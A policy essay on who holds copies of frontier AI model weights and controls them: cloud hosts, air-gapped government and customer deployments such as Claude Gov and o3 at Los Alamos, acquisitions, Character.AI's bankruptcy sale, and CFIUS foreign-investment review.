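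Cloud hosting could also lower the developer's own risk, since it would no longer have to guard its own buildings and hardware. If that risk fell from 5% to 2%, the total with three clouds would be about 4.9%, slightly below the 5% it faced without them. Whether cloud hosting lowers the total therefore depends on how much of the developer's own risk it removes. It can remove the risk of a break-in at a badly guarded server room, but not the risk of an employee with a stolen password.

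The number of hosts is also a poor measure of exposure. A model on one cloud in dozens of regions may be in more danger than a model on three clouds with one site each. Anthropic and AWS seem to have considered this when they offered Mythos in a single region. The essay on Anthropic's security policy says that ordinary commercial data centers lack the precautions of high-security government clouds, and that Anthropic probably can't see camera footage or tamper-proof records of who enters. AWS's published rules address part of this objection, but they are AWS's account of its own conduct.

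Good security at the host also doesn't stop the host's own management from deciding to copy the weights or hand them over. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with the developers whose weights they store, and a court can serve a warrant on any of them. I know of no public evidence that a host has copied a developer's weights for its own use, and a host that did so would risk its whole cloud business. But the developer would find such a copy hard to detect. The reply about better security is therefore convincing for outside thieves and lone insiders, but each additional host is still one more company that the developer has to trust.

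The table sets out what is public about each arrangement as of early December 2026.

| Partner and developer | Legal right | Known copy | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from OpenAI | Non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032 | Yes; OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it distributed weights to Microsoft | Which models, whether internal ones count, and whether Microsoft may open the files |
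| Amazon, from OpenAI | Distribution through AWS; any wider license is not public | Yes; AWS runs GPT-5.6 in its own regions | Who holds the keys, and how many sites have copies |
| Google, from OpenAI | Contract to run OpenAI's services | Likely, if the services include its models | Which models, where, and under whose keys |
| Amazon, from Anthropic | Distribution through Bedrock; other IP terms are not public | Yes, in deployment accounts that Anthropic cannot enter | Who holds the keys, and what Anthropic may audit |
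| Google, from Anthropic | Distribution through Google Cloud; other IP terms are not public | Likely, since many regions offer Claude | How Google protects the weights, and at how many sites |
| Microsoft, from Anthropic | Distribution through Foundry, with Anthropic as operator | Yes, on Azure machines since June 2026 | Who holds the keys, which sites have copies, and what Microsoft's staff can reach |
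| Apple, from Google | Right to base its own models on Gemini | Likely, for models derived from Gemini on Apple's servers | Whether Apple received the original weights, and what it may do with them |

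## Copies installed in customers', governments' and foreign data centers

Some customers want a model on machines that they or their contractors run, usually because they have data they are not allowed to send to an ordinary commercial cloud. The developer then has to place its weights at a site it does not control. Some of these sites are *air-gapped*, meaning no network connects them to the outside world.

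TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported in 2025 that Google's Gemini would be the first proprietary frontier model that businesses could run on their own premises. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this for their latest models, but both already made exceptions for the US government.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico researches nuclear weapons. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its newest supercomputer, Venado. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, Microsoft would help deploy the model, which researchers at two other nuclear laboratories,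 Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, would share.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative came to the laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. A briefcase is large enough to carry a model's weights, since even the files of Kimi K3 fit on one portable drive. By late August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network. The move to that network cut off some unclassified research projects that had been using the machine. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

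The government has the building and the Venado supercomputer, and Triad's employees run them. The August announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory does not mention who holds the encryption keys, how updates arrive, or whether OpenAI can ask for its copy back. Venado has no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI cannot monitor the model's use remotely. Updates are probably slow, since the laboratory announced o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public.

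### The life of one copy of Claude

Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude through Palantir, a software contractor, since November 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that can analyze Top Secret documents. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes these deployments in unusual detail because the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about what Anthropic could do to a model it had already delivered.

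Anthropic trains one version of Claude Gov and delivers it to a defense contractor that runs an air-gapped classified cloud. After delivery, the company "has no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model", according to a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector.

Anthropic cannot edit the copy of its model installed for the Pentagon. If the model refuses to summarize certain intelligence documents and the Pentagon wants this changed, Anthropic trains a new version and sends that. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, an online commentary that summarizes Ramasamy's statement, the cloud provider and the Pentagon's security reviewers then inspect the new version, and the customer retires the old one only after confirming that the new one performs as expected. The Pentagon tested updates before deploying them in June and November 2025.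 If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in the installed version, its correction would have to go through the same process.

Anthropic's policy for government customers prohibits using the model for mass surveillance of Americans. On its public service, Anthropic has safeguards that can detect and stop harmful activity as it happens, but it has no access to the model in use on the classified network. If an analyst there used the model for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have to hear about it from someone else. It could then complain, sue, or refuse to supply the next version, but the existing copy would continue to work.

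If a government customer stopped using Claude, the contractor and the government would have to delete the installed copies, and Anthropic would have little way to check that they had finished. In March 2026, before the district court intervened, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic had an interest in denying that it could switch Claude off, since the Pentagon was calling the company a potential saboteur, but the evidence for its account is fairly strong. A Pentagon official had alleged that Anthropic might alter the weights on its own, but in a later declaration the official did not dispute Ramasamy's statement. The government's lawyer knew of no such ability either, though the Pentagon was still auditing the matter. Ramasamy's statement also suggests that the contractor or the government holds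 the keys, because if the servers needed a key from Anthropic at every restart, Anthropic could stop the model by withholding it.

### Keeping the developer's staff inside

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for classified work. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates and updates the "safety stack", the protective software around them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances assist the government. The company will not install models on "edge devices", hardware in the field, where the models might control autonomous weapons. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

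If this works as described, a developer can keep some oversight of a classified deployment by placing its own cleared staff and software inside it. OpenAI did not name the cloud company or explain who holds the keys. The cloud-only rule is specific to this agreement with the Pentagon. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had delivered weights to a supercomputer that another department controls.

Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks in April 2026. The Next Web described the deal as API access on air-gapped systems, but requests cannot leave an air-gapped network, so the weights must be on machines inside it. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the model.

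### Gemini on customers' premises

Google also sells installed copies of Gemini to businesses and other governments through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in customers' own buildings. In the connected option, Google manages the hardware over a network. The air-gapped option is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies, according to Sambi (2026), a Google vice president.

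Google relies on confidential computing to keep the customer from reading the weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers to Confidential VMs (virtual machines with encrypted memory) and to remote attestation, in which the hardware proves to a distant party what software it is running. According to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, this protection also appeals to customers because it hides their prompts. An air-gapped machine cannot report to a distant party, so something on site has to check its software instead.

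The smallest version is a single server. Dell makes it with eight Nvidia chips, Google certifies it, and the cloud company Cirrascale offers Gemini on it, according to *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The headline adds that the model vanishes when someone pulls the plug. This would make sense if the unencrypted weights exist only in memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. An encrypted copy might well remain on the server's drives, because otherwise the customer would need a new delivery after every power cut.

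### Sites abroad

SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government agencies and KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, among the early adopters. If the agencies run Gemini on their own premises, the weights of a US frontier model are already in buildings that a foreign government controls.

Larger "sovereign" sites, which promise a country computing power on its own soil, divide control differently. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. OpenAI could monitor and update its models there much as it does at home. However, the building would be under Emirati law, and the authorities could enter it whatever the contract says. The plan is not evidence that OpenAI will send its best weights, which may need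 a US export license.

The table compares who controls what in each arrangement. Where the terms are not public, it gives the likeliest reading.

| Deployment | Building and machines | Staff | Keys | Can the developer monitor, update or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 at Los Alamos | US government | Triad | Undisclosed | No remote monitoring; rights to update or withdraw undisclosed |
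| Claude Gov on classified clouds | Defense contractors | Contractors | Probably with the contractor or government | Can only offer updates |
| OpenAI's models for the Pentagon | An unnamed cloud company | The cloud company's, plus cleared OpenAI engineers | Undisclosed | Can monitor use and update its filters, by its own account; may end the contract |
| Gemini, connected | Customer's building, Google-managed machines | Google manages the machines, perhaps remotely | Undisclosed | Probably all three |
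| Gemini, air-gapped | Customer's or provider's building, Google-supplied or certified machines | Depends on the contract | Undisclosed | Only through someone on site |
| Stargate UAE (plan of 2025) | G42 builds the site | OpenAI and Oracle | Undisclosed | Probably all three, while it operates the site |

### Why customers want a copy

Customers want their own copies partly for secrecy and partly because they worry about being cut off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. An air-gapped copy in one of those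 countries would have kept working, even if using it had become illegal.

The Pentagon has a similar worry about developers themselves. Google left Project Maven, a program for analyzing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* recounts that analysts who had been promised AI tools went without them, and some programs had to start again. If Google had already installed a working model that it could not switch off, the analysts could at least have kept using that version.

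That version would soon have been out of date, though. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes a remark that AI in three months will be totally different from today's. A customer with an installed copy still depends on the developer for new versions, and perhaps for repairs to specialized hardware. But the customer is protected from losing the model overnight, so it has time to find another supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can control where and how models run, but cannot keep pace with the leaders in training frontier models.

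### The developer's loss of control

An installed copy gives the customer independence by reducing the developer's control. The copy keeps its trained refusals unless someone removes them, but monitoring is much harder to preserve. Filters can run inside the customer's network, but the developer can't see what they catch unless the customer reports it or lets the developer's staff in. The district court noted evidence that Anthropic had pressed for contractual limits on the Pentagon because it could not technically stop uses it disagreed with.

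Encryption cannot easily satisfy both the developer and the customer. A developer protects its weights best by keeping the keys, but it can then switch the model off by withholding them, which many customers want to rule out. If the keys are kept on site, the developer can no longer do this, but only the hardware prevents the customer from reading the weights.

In principle, the developer and customer could compromise by sealing the keys in tamper-resistant hardware that stops working after, say, a year unless the developer renews it. The customer would be safe from a sudden cutoff, and an abandoned copy would eventually expire. But the hardware would have to resist a determined owner, and experts consider such hardware unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists what AI security most needed.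 Wider use of confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth.

### Whether a sealed site is safer

An air-gapped classified site has security advantages over a commercial cloud because hackers cannot reach its machines directly over the internet, guards control the building, and the staff have passed background checks. Few thieves could get a copy out of Los Alamos, and an attacker with a choice of targets would probably try a commercial data center first.

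These measures are weaker against insiders. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, took a large number of secret files from the US National Security Agency. Model weights are large, which makes copying them easier to notice, but only if the site monitors for it. The developer would not see the warning signs and might never learn of a theft from a classified network. "Air-gapped" also describes only the network, so a single server in a company's back office can be air-gapped without guards or cleared staff.

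The sealed copy also usually exists alongside the cloud copies, so even a very safe site slightly raises the total risk, as each extra cloud host does. The exception is a site with its own model, such as a specialized version that exists nowhere else. That version can stay out of the commercial cloud altogether, although the developer still has to protect the machines it was trained on.

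## Buying the company, or the license, that carries the weights

A developer that rents servers from a cloud company, or installs a copy of its model for a customer, still owns the weights. It can also sell them or sell rights to them, usually as part of a larger deal, in four main ways:

- In a *company purchase*, the buyer acquires the developer itself. The developer goes on owning its weights, but the buyer now controls the developer.
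- In an *asset purchase*, the buyer takes the items on an agreed list. If the list includes the weights, the seller has to deliver the files and should then delete its own.
- In a *license-and-hire deal*, the buyer hires much of the developer's staff and licenses its technology. The developer keeps its weights, and the buyer may receive a second copy.
- In a *bankruptcy sale*, a developer that cannot pay its debts sells its assets under a court's supervision. This is usually an asset purchase too, but the buyer takes the assets free of most earlier claims on them.

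### SpaceX and xAI

In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). An unnamed source in Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* said that xAI's investors would get 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. SpaceX therefore paid xAI's owners, and xAI kept its assets. The deal closed on February 2, according to Nevada records cited in B2B News' *SpaceX absorbs xAI before IPO* (2026), which list SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings, xAI's holding company.

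Such a deal doesn't require anyone to copy a file, so Grok's weights could stay on the same servers, under the same legal owner. But SpaceX's managers can now tell xAI to share the weights with any other part of the group, and xAI would not be disclosing them to an outsider. More people may then have access to them, including people xAI never vetted.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the models

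In 2024, three large companies each licensed an AI startup's models and hired some of its staff. In March, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive license to its models. In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of its team, and licensed its models, its AI agent technology and some of its datasets. In August, Google hired Character.AI's two founders and took a non-exclusive license to its language models. Both had worked at Google before, and Character.AI had raised $193 million by then, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

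All three startups survived and kept their models. It is unclear from the public statements about these deals whether the buyers received weights. Inflection announced that it would host its newest model on Microsoft's cloud, so those weights were going to Microsoft's machines anyway. Amazon and Google may have received copies too, or they may have mainly wanted the staff. Where the license is non-exclusive, the startup may also license its models to others.

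Buyers may prefer this kind of deal because they avoid the startup's debts and lawsuits, and perhaps a merger review. But regulators can still review it. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

After its founders left, Character.AI switched to open models from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control*. Its competitors could download the same models. Google now had the two people who had led Character.AI's work on its own models, and rights to those models.

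### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell or license all or most of its assets "free and clear" of claims.

Character.ai first made another license-and-hire deal, this time with Disney. According to court papers described in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026), Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to spend about $180 million on their pay and retention over three years. It offered the company $20 million for a license to nine patents and to the code for training its models, running them and keeping them safe. The license did not include the finished models, so Disney would get the know-how without a working model, the reverse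 of what a weight thief gets.

Character.AI put the weights into a separate sale. Its list of assets outside Disney's license included all its AI models and weights, the app, the brand, users' chats and the same nine patents, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026). Disney's license to the patents is non-exclusive, so another company can own them. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million.

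Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The announcement again listed AI models among the assets, so the weights are part of the sale, but as of December 5 the buyer does not own them. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around December 31.

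These may not be the weights that Google licensed in 2024. "All" models would include the old ones if Character.AI still has them. Smirks and Pangs would then own them, while Google would have a license and perhaps a copy. Google's license would probably survive, because US bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep its rights to intellectual property when the licensor goes bankrupt. If Character.AI deleted the old models, the buyer would get mainly altered versions of models that anyone can download.

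The price also suggests that the weights are far from the frontier. The $32 million covers the app and brand as well, and it is less than half of what RAND estimates OpenAI spent to train GPT-4. The sale is useful mainly as a precedent for how a bankruptcy court might treat more dangerous weights.

### Exposure before a deal closes

Before committing to a purchase, a buyer does due diligence, which means checking the company for hidden problems. If the company is an AI developer, the buyer will want to know how well the model works, what it costs to run and whether the developer had the right to use its training data. The buyer can learn most of this from API access and documents. If it wants to look inside the model, it can send an expert for a supervised inspection. The seller takes the greatest risk if it hands over a copy for testing, because most prospective buyers never buy.

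A search for a buyer can involve many outsiders. Character.AI's involved 28 potential buyers and drew one unusable offer, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). If the company had given each of them the weights to test, 28 outsiders would have had a copy, and nearly all of them would have bought nothing.

When the buyer is a competitor, the two sides often use a *clean team*, a small group that is allowed to see the seller's secrets but reports only its conclusions to the buyer's managers. Its members are typically outside lawyers and consultants, plus a few employees who do not work on competing products. For example, the clean team could run the seller's model on difficult coding tasks and report the scores without revealing the architecture to the buyer's own model developers. Companies designed clean teams mainly to comply with competition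 law and protect trade secrets. Clean teams limit who learns the secrets, but they don't make the team's laptops harder to hack.

The risk can increase after the two sides sign. Engineers planning how to combine the systems may want the weights on the buyer's machines early so that everything works on the first day. If a regulator then blocks the deal, the buyer has a copy it has no right to, and the seller has to trust the buyer to delete it.

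Hiring the staff early causes a similar problem without any transfer of files. On September 18, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy, Disney signed agreements with Character.AI, including one on services during the transition. State attorneys general objected that Disney would keep the former chief executive and other staff even if another bidder won, according to Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026). With three quarters of its employees gone, Character.AI may well have relied on Disney's new staff to keep its app running. If so, people on Disney's payroll were still handling models that Disney had not bought.

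### Licenses when the owner changes

A deal can also change who controls an existing license to the weights. Suppose a developer has licensed its weights to an investor, and the developer's main rival then buys the investor. The rival now controls a company entitled to the weights, even though the developer never agreed to share anything with the rival.

Many licenses prohibit *assignment*, meaning transfer to another company. US courts usually apply this rule to non-exclusive patent and copyright licenses even when the contract doesn't mention it. But the rule may not help the developer here, because the investor is still the same company and has not transferred its license to anyone. Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled this way on one common form of merger in *Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013), but a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a similar deal in 1991. A *change-of-control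 clause* removes the doubt by letting the developer end the license, or refuse consent, if someone else takes over the licensee. The developer needs the clause in place before it sends any files, and the clause should require the licensee to delete the files as well as stop using them.

In bankruptcy, a company can often transfer its contracts to a buyer even if the contracts prohibit it. Character.AI listed 55 contracts for Smirks and Pangs to take over. Licenses to patents and copyrights are usually an exception, so a bankrupt company generally cannot sell its license to someone else's weights without the owner's consent. The exception makes little difference for published models. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, are non-transferable, but nearly any buyer can accept the same license for itself.

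### The duty to creditors

A solvent developer can refuse to sell its weights to a buyer it doesn't trust, but a bankrupt one has less freedom to refuse. Its managers must get as much as they reasonably can for its creditors, and the judge reviews whether they have. Character.AI's stated aim was to "facilitate a value-maximizing sale" (Knapp, 2026, *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*).

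The auction rules let the company accept "higher or otherwise better" offers. A lower offer from a safer buyer might count as better, particularly if selling to a risky one would invite lawsuits that delay payment. But creditors would probably object if choosing the safer of two bidders cost them $10 million.

The sale also shows that a court may at first know little about a buyer. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs as its opening bidder and tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge then let Smirks and Pangs serve only if Character.AI named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

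Under US bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal data would break a company's privacy policy, the court may need to appoint an independent ombudsman to advise on it. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for one in this case. The judge did not require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). There is no equivalent procedure for dangerous model weights. A government may review a foreign buyer, as happened when Meta tried to buy the AI company Manus, but a domestic buyer such as Octave would not normally face such a review.

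### Whether the seller's safety promises bind the buyer

Developers promise to test models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and restrict certain uses. When a developer is sold, its contracts and legal duties normally continue because it is still the same legal entity. Its voluntary policies also continue, but the new owner can change them. Developers also rewrite these policies without a sale, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

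In an asset purchase, the seller's promises don't bind the buyer unless the contract, a court order or a statute says they do. This issue arose over privacy and child safety in Character.AI's sale. In October, 39 states and Washington, D.C., set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. The company's draft contract contained none of them and offered the assets "as is", according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

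The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 offered more on paper. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) describes the statements Character.AI made in it about users' consent, age checks and minors. Those statements expire when the sale closes, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments of its own for the period afterwards. The contract also requires a court order that imposes no obligations the buyer has not accepted. Even if the statements lasted longer, they would do little for users, because a seller makes them to assure the buyer about what it is getting.

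Character.AI's announcement in December was more reassuring. The company described the buyer as committed to "high safety and privacy standards" and said that no accounts of users under 18 would transfer. The exclusion of minors is specific, and the company described it as a term of the deal. The commitment on safety and privacy is much harder to enforce, unless the judge writes it into the order approving the sale.

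Supporters of holding the buyer to the developer's security promises can argue that a promise has little value if a sale cancels it. A developer may have won a government's or partner's trust by promising to keep its weights secure, and the weights are just as dangerous after the sale. US regulators have taken a similar position on privacy. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official warned both companies that WhatsApp would still have to keep its privacy promises to users after the sale.

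The analogy is weaker for promises about weights. WhatsApp's users had handed over their data because of the company's promises, whereas the public gave a developer nothing in return for its safety policy. Legislation could fill this gap, but it can fail to cover some buyers. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or begun to, so it might not cover a company that bought finished weights and trained nothing.

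Opponents can argue that conditions drive buyers away, which harms creditors and may leave the weights with a collapsing company that can no longer pay anyone to guard them. Character.AI's banker blamed lawsuits and regulatory trouble for the lack of offers. But the winning bid was more than three times the opening one, even without the minors' accounts, so at least one substantial restriction didn't prevent a sale. A buyer may also have better security than the seller, and rules written for the seller's systems might not suit it. That is a good reason to let a buyer propose equivalent protections, but not to exempt it from protecting the weights.

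A government or a rival developer could also satisfy creditors by paying a bankrupt company to delete its weights. There is a precedent in the bankruptcy of Toysmart, an online toy store that tried to sell its customer list in 2000 despite having promised never to share it. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that would have allowed a sale only to a buyer who accepted the store's privacy policy. Instead, a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Paying for deletion would be cheap for a model like Character.AI's but very expensive for a frontier model, and someone would still have to find every copy.

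## Foreign investment screening as a check on who can acquire a developer

Foreign investment screening lets a government review a foreign buyer's purchase of all or part of a local company, and block the deal or attach conditions. The US screening body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. It can also review bankruptcy sales.

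CFIUS reviews investments, but weights can be transferred without one. Whether CFIUS can examine a deal depends on what the foreign party buys, what rights come with the purchase, and how the law classifies the developer's technology.

### How a CFIUS review works

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. The buyer and the target together file either a short declaration or a full notice, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). CFIUS has 30 days to answer a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, begin its own review, or say that it cannot decide from the declaration alone.

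A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more. If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose a *mitigation agreement*, which sets binding conditions such as denying the buyer access to certain technology. If no conditions would be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to prohibit it or order the buyer to sell.

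That adds up to 105 days, but companies can get more time by withdrawing a notice and filing again. CFIUS told Congress that parties withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51. They abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they rejected the ones it proposed. The president prohibited the deals in only two of that year's notices.

Companies that don't file take a risk, because CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, as HSF Kramer notes, while a cleared deal is normally safe from a second review. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of deals that might have needed its attention. It looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. Most of the others may have been harmless, but an unfiled deal also seems to have a good chance of escaping close attention.

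### Control and minority stakes

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the business makes. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the investor never uses it. No fixed ownership percentage defines it. In the regulations' examples, a foreign fund with 7% of the votes and a right to terminate significant contracts has control, while an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not.

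A smaller stake can also trigger a review, but only if the company is in a sensitive category and the investor gets at least one of these:

- a board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate a director
- a say in important decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data
- access to "material nonpublic technical information"

A company is in a sensitive category if it develops critical technology, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about US citizens. Some investors from close allies are exempt from the rule on minority stakes, but not from the rule on control. The Gulf states are not among those allies.

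### Whether model weights are a critical technology

The regulations define critical technology by referring to other lists, mainly those used for export control, rather than by how dangerous the technology is (eCFR, *Critical technologies*). A developer's weights can therefore gain or lose this status when the Commerce Department changes an export rule, even if CFIUS changes nothing.

In January 2025 Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models (Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The rule imposed the license requirement for regional stability, and items controlled for that reason count as critical technology. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of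 Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditor. Developers of these models therefore still had a critical technology under the legal definition, even though Commerce was not enforcing the control.

That seems to have ended on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule. Commerce's June order requiring Anthropic to get licenses for two models doesn't obviously restore the status, because the definition depends on listed items, not on orders to single companies. Weights could still qualify another way, for example if a military version were on the US list of defense articles.

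A large developer is probably still in a sensitive category because of its users' data. The regulations cover identifiable health data on more than a million people, and a popular chatbot could easily collect that much. That threshold doesn't apply to companies that tailor products to national security agencies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

But this path leaves out the weights themselves. Technical information counts as "material" only if it is necessary to develop or produce a critical technology, or if it reveals how critical infrastructure works. If weights are not a critical technology, an investor could receive a full copy of them without triggering a review on that ground. The rules would count an investor's say over the release of users' data, but not over the release of the weights. This difference is odd for a national security law, and it results only from what the export list covers.

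### Three deals under the current rules

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund pays $9 billion for 3% of a US developer valued at $300 billion, and gets no board seat, special information or say in the company's decisions. CFIUS has no power to review the purchase, because the regulations exclude purely passive holdings of 10% or less, regardless of their dollar value. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, includes a similar example with a 7% stake.

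Suppose the fund also gets the right to send an observer to board meetings. CFIUS can then review the deal if the developer is in a sensitive category, even though the observer cannot vote. A change in an existing investor's rights can also trigger a review, so the fund can't avoid one by buying the shares first and getting the observer right a year later.

The parties probably wouldn't have to file, though. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing at least 30 days before closing in two situations. In the first, a buyer in which a foreign government holds at least 49% acquires 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive company. The second involves a critical technology that the company would need a license to export to the investor. A 3% stake is far too small for the government rule, and the technology rule doesn't apply to unlisted weights.

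Finally, CFIUS can review a private foreign company's outright purchase of a US developer of any size, whether or not the developer's technology is sensitive, but the parties again may not have to file. CFIUS cannot review a purchase of only the weights, because the regulations' examples don't treat buying proprietary software alone as buying a US business. The purchase does count if it also includes the seller's customer lists, branding and domain names. CFIUS could therefore have reviewed a foreign purchase of everything in Character.AI's auction, but not of the model files alone.

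The table shows how the export status of the weights changes the result.

| Deal | Weights not on the export list | Weights on the list, with a license needed for this investor |
|---|---|---|
| 3% stake, no rights | No review | No review |
| 3% stake and an observer seat | Review possible if the developer is sensitive for another reason, such as its data; filing voluntary | Review possible; filing mandatory |
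| 3% stake and a copy of the weights | Probably no review | Review possible; filing mandatory |
| Purchase of the whole developer by a private company | Review possible; filing usually voluntary | Review possible; filing mandatory |
| Purchase of the weights alone | No review | No CFIUS review, but an export license is needed |

### State funds that own part of a frontier developer

Foreign state funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded by the state fund Mubadala and G42, reportedly joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. In December 2024 xAI named MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority among its investors. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026. When SpaceX bought xAI, investors' stakes in xAI became shares in a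 rocket company with large defense contracts.

Anthropic gained its first large Gulf shareholder in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares. A Mubadala company bought about $500 million of them, probably around 3% of Anthropic at the time. The shares reportedly carried no voting rights. Anthropic later took money directly from state funds, including Qatar's in September 2025, and MGX and Singapore's GIC in February 2026.

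The companies did not announce the funds' percentage stakes or whether the funds received observer seats or technical information, so we can't tell from the announcements which holdings CFIUS could review. With few exceptions, CFIUS must keep even the existence of a filing confidential, but the president must announce a decision. I know of no presidential order against any of these holdings. CFIUS may have cleared them, lacked power over them, or never looked at them.

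Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States in 2025, Saudi investors filed four and Qatari investors filed none. These published totals cover every industry and include refiled notices, so they don't show how many deals involved AI developers. The Treasury began a pilot program that year to speed up reviews for investors it already knows, which might suit large state funds.

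Two cases involving AI chip companies show that CFIUS examines investment from the Gulf. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made Prosperity7, a fund owned by Saudi Aramco, sell its stake in the chip startup Rain AI after a CFIUS review. CFIUS also reviewed G42's investment in the chip company Cerebras. The two companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it.

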